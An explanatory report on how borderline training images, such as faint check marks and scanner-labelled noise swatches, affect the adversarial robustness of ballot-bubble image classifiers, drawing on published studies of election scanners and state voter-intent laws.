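# How borderline images in training data affect the robustness of image classifiers

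## Decision boundaries, borderline images and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "horse" for a photograph, "healthy" or "diseased" for an eye scan, or "blank" or "marked" for a printed oval on a ballot. Developers collect images and label them with their known classes. A training procedure then sets the classifier's rule by adjusting the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. These labeled images, called the training set, therefore largely determine where one class ends and the next begins.

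Borderline images are hard to assign to a class. On a ballot, for example, a voter may rest a pen on an oval and leave a dot, or draw a small check mark instead of filling in the oval. A classifier trained without such marks will often misread them, which is a good reason to include them. But if the training set contains a faint check mark labelled "vote" and a blank oval labelled "no vote", the gap between the two classes may be narrow, and a change too slight for anyone to notice can then make the classifier read a blank oval as a vote. Robustness is resistance to such slight changes. How much borderline training images increase or reduce it depends on what the images look like, who labelled them and which features the classifier uses.

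### What a trained classifier computes

A classifier receives a greyscale image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats this list as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses images of printed ovals, or bubbles, cropped from scanned ballots. These images measure 40 by 50 pixels, so each image is a point in a space of 2,000 dimensions.

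A neural network passes the list through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. It ends with one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people usually read as probabilities. The network's answer is the class with the highest number. Training lowers the loss, which grows as the score of the correct class falls.

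The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer switches from one class to another. For classes i and j, with logits f_i and f_j, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define it as

B_ij = { x : f_i(x) = f_j(x) }

that is, as the images on which the two scores tie. With 2,000 pixels and two classes it is, in general, a surface of 1,999 dimensions.

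The margin of an image is its distance to the nearest point of the boundary. The logit margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. *Does simple trump complex?*, a 2025 paper on strategies for adversarial robustness, uses both. The logit margin is zero on the boundary, but elsewhere its size is a poor measure of distance, because multiplying every logit by ten makes the logit margin ten times larger without moving the boundary.

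Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right, meaning that they fall on the correct side of the decision boundary. It does not measure how far the images lie from the boundary.

### Measuring a change to an image

Researchers define distance using several norms. A norm is a rule that turns the list of pixel changes into one number.

- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.
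- L1 is the total change, the sum of all pixel changes with their signs dropped.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L0 is the number of pixels that changed at all.

The choice of norm can determine which of two changes to an image counts as larger. Scanners commonly store grey in 255 steps. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, darkening all 2,000 pixels of a ballot bubble by 8 steps is a change of 0.031 in L∞, about 63 in L1, about 1.4 in L2 and 2,000 in L0. Turning one white pixel black is a change of 1 in all four norms. The single-pixel change is therefore about thirty times larger than the overall darkening by L∞, but about sixty times smaller by L1. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such norm matches human perception perfectly. Resistance in one norm also doesn't guarantee resistance in another. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example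 Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for testing ballot classifiers under several norms.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Given a correctly classified image x, an image x′ is an adversarial example if its distance from x is at most ε and the classifier assigns it to a wrong class. ε is called the perturbation budget. For the L∞ distance, it is usually given in multiples of 1/255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each pixel to change by up to 0.031.

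*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states the underlying assumption that changes within the budget do not alter the true class. This assumption fails for large budgets. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. The assumption can also fail for small budgets when the starting image is borderline. Slightly darkening a picture of a dog does not change what it shows, but two election officials might disagree about how to read a pen dot that has been slightly darkened.

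Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under a stated attack and budget. If the exact margin of every test image were known, robust accuracy at budget ε could be computed directly as the share of images correctly classified with a margin greater than ε. Computing exact margins is usually infeasible for networks of realistic size, so researchers search for adversarial examples instead. Finding one at distance d proves that the margin is at most d, but a failed search does not prove that the margin exceeds the budget. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses adversarial examples as upper bounds on the distance to the boundary.

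Random noise is easier to produce, but searching for the worst case can find rare failures that noise is likely to miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching that failure.

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which needs full access to the model. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether darkening or lightening each pixel would make the classifier's answer worse. PGD takes a small step in that direction, moves the image back to the nearest permitted one if it has left the budget, and repeats. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary network with a clean accuracy of 99.2%, and a one-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.3 cut its accuracy to 6.4%. A second network, trained on adversarial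 examples, had a clean accuracy of 98.8%. Its robust accuracy was 95.6% under the one-step attack, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. The network and the budget were the same in all three measurements, so a robust accuracy means little unless the attack is named.

AutoAttack reduces this dependence on the tester's choices by combining four searches into one fixed test. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It consists of two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, another gradient method called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models that earlier papers had presented as robust. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop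 exceeded 10%.

Much of that gap came from weak or badly tuned attacks, and some of it from gradient masking, where the gradient fails to guide the attack and the model looks more robust than it is. Rounding can cause this. When a network gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, the gradient of the usual loss is so close to 0 that a computer with limited precision rounds it to 0. PGD then has no direction to follow and stops near the original image. Croce and Hein showed this on a published model by dividing all its logits by a constant. This left the decision boundary where it was but restored the gradient, which gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness. Mahmood and colleagues found the same rounding in ballot classifiers trained in the ordinary way, without any defence.

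Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list signs that a defence may appear robust only because it masks gradients. One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones, attacks without access to the model succeed more often than attacks with it, or random noise finds errors that the gradient search missed. Two other signs are that allowing larger changes to the image does not make an attack more successful, and that an attack with no limit on those changes succeeds less than 100% of the time, when it should defeat any classifier. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly.

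### Three kinds of training image near a boundary

Borderline images, artificial near-boundary images and adversarial examples all lie in the region between classes, and readers can easily mistake results about one for results about another.

A borderline image is one whose correct class is hard to settle, either for people or under the written rules, regardless of what a model outputs. On ballots, these are the marginal marks: check marks, crosses, faint or partial fills, and pen rests, which are small dots that voters leave by resting the pen on the paper without meaning to vote. Mahmood and colleagues note that the rules for reading marginal marks vary across municipalities. The label therefore records a human or legal decision that another office might have made differently.

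Artificial near-boundary images come from a generator. Mahmood and colleagues generated swatches of random noise with a total darkness close to the point at which an optical scanner switches from "blank" to "marked", and used the scanner to label them. The swatches do not resemble the marks voters make on ballots. They also lie near the scanner's decision boundary, which will differ from that of a neural network trained on them. Kamal and colleagues later switched to computer-generated check marks, crosses, scribbles and pen rests, which were labeled by hand. These images are also artificial, but they imitate the borderline images that occur in real use.

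Adversarial examples in a training set begin as ordinary images. An attack alters a plainly blank bubble until the current model reads it as marked, and the altered picture goes into training with its old label, "blank". This is adversarial training, which comes in several variants. In the version of Mądry and colleagues, training looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

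where L is the loss, δ the alteration and y the label. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The label y is the same before and after the alteration.

An image can be near a decision boundary without being borderline. Paiton and colleagues took 100 test photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, that the networks under study all classified correctly. Around each photograph they looked for mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close, and they found dozens. For the ordinarily trained network, the changes needed to reach the boundary became visible only beyond the 50th direction, compared with about the 20th after adversarial training. Adversarial training had moved the boundary farther from the photographs and flattened it. The training method also affected the distance to the boundary far more than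 the network's architecture or test accuracy did.

The labels on the three kinds of image constrain the boundary in different ways. If the training set includes a faint check mark labelled "vote", any model that fits it must place the boundary between that check mark and the blank bubbles. If the old boundary was further out, it must move closer to the blanks. A swatch labelled "marked" can have the same effect. An altered blank that is still labelled "blank" pushes the boundary the other way, because the altered image must now fall on the blank side. In *Feedback Learning for Improving the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Song, Wang and Li (2019) describe such examples as pushing the boundary towards the other class. They place each example 1.5 to 2 times as far from the original image as the measured boundary, to ensure that it lies on the wrong side before retraining.

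Both effects are tendencies and have exceptions. Adversarial training requires a decision boundary that stays outside a region around every training image. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could not learn such a boundary and instead gave the same answer for every input. Borderline images can push the boundary away or pull it towards them, depending on their labels.

### Why the closest examples fix the boundary

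The influence of nearby examples is clearest in the support vector machine, or SVM. A linear SVM multiplies each pixel by a weight, then sums the results and an offset b to get the score w·x + b. It classifies a ballot bubble as "marked" if the score is positive and "blank" if it is negative. Each bubble image has 2,000 pixels, so the SVM needs 2,000 weights and one offset, matching the 2,001 parameters Mahmood and colleagues report for theirs. The boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero, and the L2 margin of an image is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w.

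If the two classes can be separated at all, many flat surfaces will usually do it. The SVM picks the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest training images on either side. With labels y of +1 for marked and −1 for blank, this amounts to

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i (w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every training image i.

Images that meet the condition with exact equality lie at distance 1/‖w‖ from the boundary. These are the support vectors. Every other image meets its condition with room to spare, so deleting it, or moving it further away, leaves the solution unchanged. Ten thousand heavily inked bubbles have no effect on the boundary if a handful of faint ones lie closer. (Real data often overlap, and practical SVMs then tolerate some violations at a price, but images deep inside their own class still have no influence.)

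In one dimension, the most robust boundary between two training points is their midpoint. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) uses training points at −1 and +1 and a threshold x*. The robustness margin is the distance from x* to the nearer point, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when x* is 0.

Neural networks have no such rule built in. As Song and colleagues stress, they minimise error, and the margin is a by-product. *ROBY* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites measurements by Mickisch and colleagues in which the boundary kept moving closer to natural images during training. Nobody had explained this movement, though adversarial training seemed able to prevent it. Examples near the boundary still affect a network's training more than distant ones, because of how the usual loss works. Its gradient with respect to each logit is the predicted probability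 minus the correct one. For the correct class, the size of this gradient is 0.001 when the network already gives that class a probability of 0.999, and 0.5, or 500 times as large, when the image lies on the boundary between two classes.

### A toy example: average darkness

Suppose a classifier responds only to the average darkness of a bubble, from 0 for white to 1 for black, and places its threshold midway between the darkest "no vote" and the lightest "vote" in its training set. If all blank bubbles have darkness 0.05 and all filled ones 0.80, the threshold is (0.05 + 0.80)/2 = 0.425. A blank bubble then has to darken by 0.375, or about 96/255, before the classifier counts it as a vote.

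If the training data also includes pen rests at 0.07, labelled "no vote", and faint check marks at 0.15, labelled "vote", the closest examples with opposite labels are a pen rest and a check mark. The threshold falls to their midpoint, (0.07 + 0.15)/2 = 0.11. A blank bubble is then classified as a "vote" once it darkens by 0.06, about 15/255.

| Training images | Threshold | Blank flips after darkening by | Filled flips after lightening by |
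|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and filled | 0.425 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| With pen rests only | 0.435 | 0.385 | 0.365 |
| With faint check marks only | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| With both | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.69 |

Only the check marks make the blanks less robust. Pen rests on their own move the threshold slightly away from the blanks, because they have the same label as the blanks and lie further out. The filled bubbles become much harder to erase. The old threshold of 0.425 also had a flaw, since it made the classifier miss every faint check mark.

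Adversarial training can restore some of the distance between the blanks and the threshold. Adding copies of the blanks darkened by 0.05, still labelled "no vote", puts the darkest "no vote" at 0.10 and moves the threshold to 0.125. A blank then flips after being darkened by 0.075 instead of 0.06. But pen rests and check marks are only 0.08 apart, so no threshold can protect both against changes of more than 0.04. With larger changes, a darkened pen rest and a lightened check mark can have the same darkness but opposite labels.

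These numbers are invented, and real networks use more than darkness, which changes the conclusion as well as the figures. If the check mark is a thin dark stroke, with paper at 0.05, ink at 0.80 and about 267 of the 2,000 pixels inked, its average darkness is still 0.15, only 0.10 above a blank. But its L∞ distance from the blank is 0.75, because each inked pixel differs by that much. A classifier that responded to strokes could in principle keep an L∞ margin of 0.375 from both images, the same margin the blanks had before any check mark entered the training set. This pair of images therefore does not force a loss of robustness. Experiments are needed to show whether a trained network learns a boundary like that or one closer to a darkness threshold.

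## Humboldt County's ballots: training on marks that voters made

Most ballot scanners in the United States work much like the darkness classifier in the example above. The scanner makes a digital image of the ballot, finds each voting target (the printed oval or box beside a choice) and computes s, the average shading inside it. Barretto, Chown and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Accuracy of Ballot Scanners Using Supervised Learning*, describe the rule that turns this number into a vote:

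- If s ≥ α, the scanner records a vote.
- If s < β, it records no vote.
- If β ≤ s < α, it sets the ballot aside for adjudication, in which election officials look at the mark and decide.

Some scanners have only the upper threshold, α, and never flag marks for adjudication. Barretto and colleagues modelled their scanner on the system made by Dominion, whose scanners were used in parts of 28 states in 2021. They inferred from patents and court documents that its default settings were α = 35% and β = 12%.

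Average shading doesn't capture a mark's shape. A thin check mark can cover less than 12% of an oval, and the scanner then drops the vote without anyone looking at it. If a voter fills an oval and then crosses it out, the extra ink makes the oval darker, so the scanner counts a vote that the voter tried to cancel.

Election officials can change the thresholds. Georgia did so in 2020, after scanners in at least five counties missed lightly marked or mismarked ballots, as Niesse (2020) reported in the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*. The Georgia State Election Board's *Definition of Vote* (2026) still sets them at 20% for a vote and 10% for adjudication.

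| Shading of the target | Dominion's default | Georgia's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | no vote | no vote |
| 11% | no vote | adjudication |
| 15% | adjudication | adjudication |
| 25% | adjudication | vote |
| 40% | vote | vote |

WUGA's *Georgia Officials Tweak Standard for Marks to Count as Votes* (2020) called the revised standard slightly more forgiving than the factory setting, but said it could still discard votes marked with a check or an X.

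### Sorting marginal marks by type

To do better than a shading threshold, researchers needed marginal marks from real voters, and Humboldt County, California, had published scans of its ballots. In *Systematic Measurement of Marginal Mark Types on Voting Ballots* (2015), Bajcsy, Li-Baboud and Brady of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used 800 of these scans, from the May 2009 election. They wanted to sort marginal marks into five types: check marks, crosses, partial fills, light fills and overfilled ovals. They did not try to decide which marks were votes.

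The researchers began without any labels. Each ballot carried a printed example of a correctly filled oval, and they averaged these examples to make a template for an ideal vote. They averaged blank ovals to make a template for an ideal non-vote. They then computed how closely the area around each target correlated with each template. The results formed two clusters, one of blank ovals and one of filled ones, with many of the checks, light fills and strikethroughs in between. The researchers set thresholds by inspection, counting a mark as marginal if its correlation was 0.21 to 0.62 with the ideal vote and 0 to 0.45 with the ideal non-vote. This gave 461 marginal marks (4.7% of all targets), 4,984 non-votes and 4,431 votes.

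Ten people then sorted the 461 marks by type on a website. The researchers kept a mark only if at least 87.5% of the assessors agreed on its type, which allowed one dissenter among eight. They also dropped ties and marks that most assessors considered properly filled. This left 168 marks, so the training set excluded every mark whose type people seriously disputed. Soft labels, which spread probability over several classes, would have let the researchers keep the disputed marks and record the disagreement.

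For each of the 168 marks, the researchers computed 33 measurements from a standard image-analysis program, 22 of their own that used the ballot's layout, and nine designed to separate the five types. A lightly filled oval, for instance, has an even grey inside, so its pixel values vary little. A cross has dark pixels along both diagonals, while a check mark's dark pixels lie mostly along one.

They trained four classifiers on nine tenths of the marks and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had been used for testing. With the nine special measurements alone, a simple logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, identified the type of about 94% of the marks. A small neural network came within 0.6 percentage points of that, a difference of one mark in 168. The best decision tree reached 90.5%. The nine measurements improved accuracy by 4% to 8%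 over the standard ones, depending on the classifier.

These figures apply to marks whose type almost everyone agreed on, so they probably overstate how well the method would do on all 461. Artificial data can also miss some of the variation in real marks. Bajcsy and colleagues drew synthetic checks, crosses and fills by computer, varying features such as position, line width and stretch. The real marks varied more, most clearly the crosses. Real checks and crosses also differed in intensity, size and shape, which the generator had not varied.

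### How often voters make marginal marks

Barretto and colleagues used ballots from Humboldt's November 2009 election and labelled far more of them. They took 23,846 of the 28,383 pages that were not blank and labelled all 149,394 targets by hand, once for the type of mark and once for whether the voter seemed to intend a vote.

| Type of mark | Targets | Share of all targets |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | 100,999 | 67.6% |
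| Properly marked | 42,165 | 28.2% |
| Lightly marked | 1,903 | 1.3% |
| X | 1,115 | 0.7% |
| Partially marked | 489 | 0.3% |
| Marked and crossed out | 316 | 0.2% |
| Check mark | 93 | 0.06% |
| Bad scan or wrong contest | 2,242 | 1.5% |
| Other | 72 | 0.05% |

The five marginal types total 3,916 marks, which is 8.5% of the marks voters made but less than 3% of all targets, because most targets on any ballot stay blank. The 8.5% figure is more useful to election officials because it measures how many marks depart from the instructions. But the training data also includes the blank targets, so marginal marks are rare in it.

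In contests that the researchers had labelled completely, the vote totals from their labels mostly matched the county's published results or differed by one or two votes. The largest gap was 15 votes out of 6,529. The researchers traced most of the discrepancies to malformed or flipped scans, which they had not labelled.

The labellers agreed less among themselves about whether a mark was "lightly", "partially" or "properly" marked, so Barretto and colleagues merged the three categories before training. This was safe because the disagreement was only about the type of mark. They had looked at the whole contest when labelling, and in every such case they found it clear that the voter meant to vote.

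The merger put 2,392 light and partial marks, 61% of all marginal marks, into the same class as the 42,165 proper marks. As in the darkness example, the Humboldt network therefore had to fit faint marks labelled "vote", although it could use shape as well as darkness.

### Training the network

Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide when some classes are this rare. A network that misread all 93 check marks and got everything else right would still score 99.94%. Barretto and colleagues therefore optimised the F1 score,

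F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where the precision P is the share of images assigned to a class that really belong to it, and the recall R is the share of the class that the network finds. A network that finds no check marks has a recall of 0 for that class and so an F1 score of 0. Optimising F1 also produced a higher overall accuracy than optimising accuracy directly, by the researchers' account.

They shrank each target to 28 by 28 pixels and trained a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as a diagonal stroke. This network had a single layer of 25 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels, followed by two layers that combined the responses into seven scores, one for each remaining category. Deeper versions fitted the training ballots well but did worse on new ones.

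The training data came from 12 of the 17 page types, each a particular layout of contests. The other five supplied 68,612 targets for the test.

A scanner has to decide about whole contests, so the researchers multiplied the network's probabilities for all the targets in a contest. If the product fell below 0.95, the contest went to a person for adjudication. At 0.99 per target, a contest with five targets passes (0.951) but one with six does not (0.941). A contest also went to adjudication if the network found three or more types of mark in it.

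### The network against the threshold

The researchers could not obtain a commercial scanner, so they wrote their own version of Dominion's method with the 35% and 12% thresholds. They also tried two combinations of this threshold method and the network. The cautious one sent a contest to adjudication if either method flagged it or if the two disagreed. The labour-saving one used the network first and applied the threshold method only where the network's output was uncertain.

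| Method | Errors in 68,612 targets | Targets sent to adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold alone | 72 (0.105%) | 2,181 (3.2%) |
| Network alone | 24 (0.035%) | 1,465 (2.1%) |
| Cautious combination | 15 (0.022%) | 3,242 (4.7%) |
| Labour-saving combination | 55 (0.080%) | 430 (0.6%) |

The network made two thirds fewer errors than the threshold method and needed a third less adjudication. Its errors came mostly from targets off centre in the cropped image and from some X marks that it classified as blank. The threshold method missed small and light marks and counted crossed-out ones.

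These error counts assume that adjudicators always decide correctly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ballot Tabulation Using Deep Learning*, object that the network owes much of its high accuracy to this assumption. The objection is fair, but the threshold method benefited from the assumption too. Excluding the adjudicated targets, the network made 24 errors in 67,147 automatic decisions (0.036%) and the threshold made 72 in 66,431 (0.108%), so the threshold's error rate is still about three times the network's. Of the 72 targets that the threshold got wrong, the network read 26 correctly, sent 31 to adjudication and got 15 wrong again, so more than half of the corrections depended on a person.

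Better thresholds would not have closed the gap. Barretto and colleagues searched for the best pair using the election's own results, which no real scanner would have. Among pairs that needed less adjudication than the network, the best (13.2% and 8.1%) was 99.862% accurate, which was worse than even the default setting. Thresholds of 99.8% and 1.7% beat the network's accuracy but sent 97% of contests to adjudication. A filled oval and one that the voter filled and then crossed out can have nearly the same shading, so no shading threshold will separate them.

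The experiment is good evidence that a network trained on real marginal marks can read them better than a threshold can. It is weaker evidence that training on those marks caused the improvement, because the researchers did not train a second network without them, and some of the gain may have come from using a network at all. They also measured only clean accuracy and attacked neither method, so the results do not show how far the blank targets lay from the network's decision boundary.

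### Pueblo County

Barretto and colleagues also wanted to know whether a network could do harm where existing scanners already work well. They used ballots from the November 2020 election in Pueblo County, Colorado. Each ballot file included the official reading of every target, after any adjudication. They selected 1,719 ballots, with 147,121 targets, from a total of 89,098 ballots and trained a new network of the same design on three quarters of the selection.

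The network agreed with the official result on all of the roughly 35,000 remaining targets, once the researchers had accounted for 36 contests in which voters had chosen too many options. They also set aside 161 targets that their software had failed to crop properly. These made up nearly 0.5% of the test set, which the paper misreports as 0.0067%.

Perfect agreement on the Pueblo ballots means less than it would on Humboldt's, because the Pueblo data contained very few marginal marks. The county may have removed ballots with unusual marks to protect voters' privacy, since a distinctive mark could identify a voter. The Pueblo scans were also pure black and white, so a mark too faint to survive the scanning would have been missing for both the labellers and the network. The test shows that a network can match a deployed system on clean ballots, but it provides little evidence about borderline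 images, because the selection of ballots had probably removed most of them.

### A mark that appeared on one ballot

Zhao and colleagues at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, Texas A&M University and Rice University tried to avoid using hand-labelled training marks. Their network classified each pixel as "mark" or "background". It processed the whole cell around a choice, including the candidate's name, so that it could also find marks outside the oval.

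The researchers produced the training labels with a conventional program that aligned each ballot with a blank template and subtracted one from the other, which was supposed to leave only the voter's ink. They knew the labels would contain errors but hoped the network would still learn the general look of a mark. They trained it on ballots from Stanislaus County, California, then adjusted it with 200 ballots from neighbouring Merced County.

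One expert labeled the 92,780 targets in the test, and three others reviewed the labels. The subtraction program missed no votes but counted 73 that were not there, typically because of stains, incomplete erasures or stray lines. The network was wrong on only 15 targets, an accuracy of 99.984%, but 13 of those errors were missed votes. Training had made it better than the subtraction program at ignoring dirt, but worse at finding unusual marks.

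Some of the missed marks had a shape that occurred on just one ballot in the dataset. The researchers acknowledge that more examples of that shape would probably have helped, but collecting them takes human effort. They instead gave the network the blank template as a second input, so that it could compare the two images. One version of this design missed 8 votes and added 4 false ones, and another missed 6 and added 7. Both found the rare marks that the original network overlooked.

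The total number of errors fell only from 15 to 12 or 13, too small a change to say much about overall accuracy. Still, the result suggests that a blank template can supply some of the information a classifier needs to read borderline images, so adding such images to the training set is not the only way to get it to read them.

### State law and the label "vote"

All these studies needed someone to decide the correct reading of each mark. In an election, the correct reading depends on the state. The Movement Advancement Project's *Voter Intent Laws* counted 48 states with a law or rule on unclear marks as of June 2026, and these laws and rules differ considerably.

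If a voter leaves the oval blank and circles the candidate's name, the circle is a vote in Maryland when officials count by hand, according to *Definition of a Vote*, a guide for the state's local election boards revised in September 2025. It is not a vote in Michigan, because *Michigan Election Law* requires a mark inside the predefined area.

The same is true of a check mark drawn between the oval and the name. Iowa counts it if the voter marked every choice that way (Iowa Legislature, 2025). New Jersey counts any type of mark that is reasonably close to the square (New Jersey Division of Elections, *Ballot Review & Determination of Voter Intent Guide*, 2025). Michigan again does not count it. The wide view that Zhao and colleagues gave their network would therefore be useful in New Jersey, but in Michigan it could produce votes that the law does not recognise.

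Even within one state, a mark's label can depend on whether a machine or a person counts the ballot. Maryland's definition for machine counts requires a filled oval, but a check mark that touches the inside of a single oval is enough in a hand count. Under the state's guide, officials are supposed to inspect absentee and provisional ballots before scanning and, where necessary, have a team copy them onto new ballots.

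Many rules also depend on the rest of the ballot. Under the California Code of Regulations, a mark is valid if it clearly represents the voter's choice and the voter used the same technique throughout. A single check mark on a ballot with otherwise filled ovals might fail that standard. It would count in Michigan, where the 2018 revision of the Bureau of Elections' *Determining the Validity of Ballot Markings* (2004) accepts a check mark inside the target even if the voter filled the other ovals. The Florida Department of State goes further than California when a card has only one race. If the voter ignored the instructions on such a card, officials cannot establish consistency and, with some exceptions, cannot count the vote. In its training cards, the Texas Secretary of State tells officials to determine whether a voter who marked an X meant to choose the candidate or to cross the candidate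 out.

Two voters may draw exactly the same X, one to choose a candidate and the other to cancel a choice. If a classifier receives only one target at a time, the two cropped images are identical but have opposite labels. No decision boundary can separate them, so the classifier will get one wrong however much data it has. Barretto and colleagues labelled the marks with the whole contest in view, but their network received only the crops. Sending contests with three or more types of mark to adjudication partly made up for the missing context.

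Labelling marks by type, as the NIST researchers did, avoids part of the difficulty. The label "check mark inside the oval" is accurate in any state, and software can apply the local rule afterwards, although rules about consistency would still require the rest of the ballot. If the law changes, only the rule needs updating. New Jersey's amended law took effect in October 2025, and "vote" and "no vote" labels made under the old text may need checking.

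Georgia also changed its rule, but not its thresholds. The amendment took effect on August 10, 2026 (Georgia State Election Board, *Rule 183-1-15-.02*, 2026). Officials must now count from the original paper ballot, not from an image exported from the voting system (Georgia State Election Board, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). That seems to keep a network that reads exported images out of the official count, though perhaps not one built into the scanner. Under the rule, a hand-made mark that shows the voter's intent "clearly and without question" also prevails over the scanner's result, whatever the threshold.

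Humboldt's public scans have no labels, so Kamal and colleagues considered them unsuitable for supervised training. Mahmood and colleagues had no scanner that could label them, and both groups used collections from the University of Connecticut instead.

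## Random-noise marks placed near a scanner's threshold

Labelling by hand limits how many marginal marks a training set can hold. Mahmood and colleagues avoided hand labelling by generating images close to an optical scanner's threshold and using the scanner's reading as the label. They trained six types of classifier twice, once on ordinary bubbles and once on ordinary bubbles plus the generated images, then attacked all twelve models. Their Connecticut experiment tests the effect of near-boundary training images more directly than the Humboldt study, which did not include this comparison.

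### The two training sets

The plain set holds 42,679 greyscale images of bubbles from Connecticut ballots, 35,429 blank and 7,250 filled. People filled in the 7,250, according to UConn Voter Center's *Voting Bubbles with Swatches*, the public record of the dataset. The set has no check marks, crosses or other marginal marks.

Adding 423,703 swatches brings the combined set to 466,382 images, about 91% of which are artificial. Every swatch has the same amount of random noise and so reflects the same amount of light, but the noise falls in different places.

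An optical lens scanner, the kind that reads multiple-choice answer sheets, labelled the images. It has one light sensor for each column of bubbles. As the page moves past, the sensors measure how much light the paper reflects, and a filled bubble reflects less than a blank one. The scanner read some swatches as "marked" and others as "blank".

The accuracy scores below imply that a little under a quarter of the swatches, roughly 100,000, were labelled "marked". Noise therefore outnumbers real filled bubbles by about 14 to 1 among the images with that label. Mahmood and colleagues also balanced the two classes during training, so nearly half of the images a model trained on were noise labelled "marked".

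### Clean accuracy

The linear SVM is the smallest of the six classifiers. SimpleCNN is a convolutional network with three layers of filters and 28,818 parameters. ResNet-20 (568,033 parameters) and VGG-16 (14.7 million) are deeper, standard convolutional networks. CaiT and Twins, with 56 to 57 million parameters each, are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others.

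After training on the plain set, all six models read at least 99.98% of new plain bubbles correctly. The table gives their accuracy on held-out images from the combined set and the swatch-trained models' accuracy on plain bubbles.

| Model | Plain-trained, on combined set | Swatch-trained, on combined set | Swatch-trained, on plain bubbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 78.9% | 59.5% | 91.7% |
| SimpleCNN | 77.8% | 91.7% | 100% |
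| VGG-16 | 78.6% | 93.0% | 99.99% |
| ResNet-20 | 78.6% | 90.9% | 99.99% |
| Twins | 78.5% | 93.6% | 100% |
| CaiT | 78.6% | 92.0% | 99.95% |

The scores of 78% to 79% are barely higher than the 77% or so that a program would get by answering "blank" every time. This estimate assumes that a model classifies every ordinary bubble correctly and every swatch as blank, so its only errors are the swatches that the scanner read as marked. At 78.5% accuracy, those swatches make up 21.5% of the images. Ordinary filled bubbles add another 1.6%, so about 23% of the images are labelled "marked".

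Accuracy on the training images fits this reading. The classes were balanced, so a model that classified every swatch as blank would get all of the blank half right but only about 7% of the marked half, for a total near 53.4%. Five of the six plain-trained models scored between 53.4% and 54.1%, and SimpleCNN scored 57.8%. The plain-trained models had evidently classified almost all swatches as blank.

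The swatch-trained models' scores of 91% to 94% measure agreement with the scanner. A swatch at the threshold might get a different label on a second scan, which would limit any model's score. ResNet-20 got 99.0% of its training images right but only 90.9% of the new ones, so it had probably memorised many individual swatches. The other four networks had no such gap.

Training with swatches lowered the SVM's accuracy on the combined set from 79% to 60%, and the SVM misread about one in eight clean blanks as votes. Mahmood and colleagues suspect that it overfitted its flat boundary to the swatches. But an overfitted model normally does well on its training images, and the SVM classified only 73% of them correctly. More likely, it could not fit the swatches. A flat boundary may be too simple for them, or the training may have kept the weights too small. Mahmood and colleagues penalized large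 weights very strongly by setting the parameter that controls the penalty to 10⁻⁸, whereas Kamal and colleagues later searched values from 0.001 to 10.

### Robust accuracy by training set

For each model, Mahmood and colleagues picked 500 blank and 500 filled bubbles that the model read correctly. They altered these with APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD that AutoAttack also uses, and limited how much any pixel could change. They never started from a swatch, so the results concern ordinary bubbles that are clearly blank or filled. The figures below come from attacks with a corrected loss, which the researchers adopted after the standard loss failed.

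| Model | 8/255, plain | 8/255, with swatches | 16/255, plain | 16/255, with swatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| SimpleCNN | 1.000 | 0.824 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| VGG-16 | 0.137 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ResNet-20 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.995 | 0 |
| CaiT | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Twins | 0.828 | 0 | 0.282 | 0 |

At 16/255, five of the six models were weaker after training on swatches, and VGG-16 was stronger. ResNet-20 changed most, falling from 0.995 to 0, and its swatch-trained version already scored 0 at 4/255. The pattern is less uniform at 8/255 because CaiT classified every altered bubble correctly with either training set.

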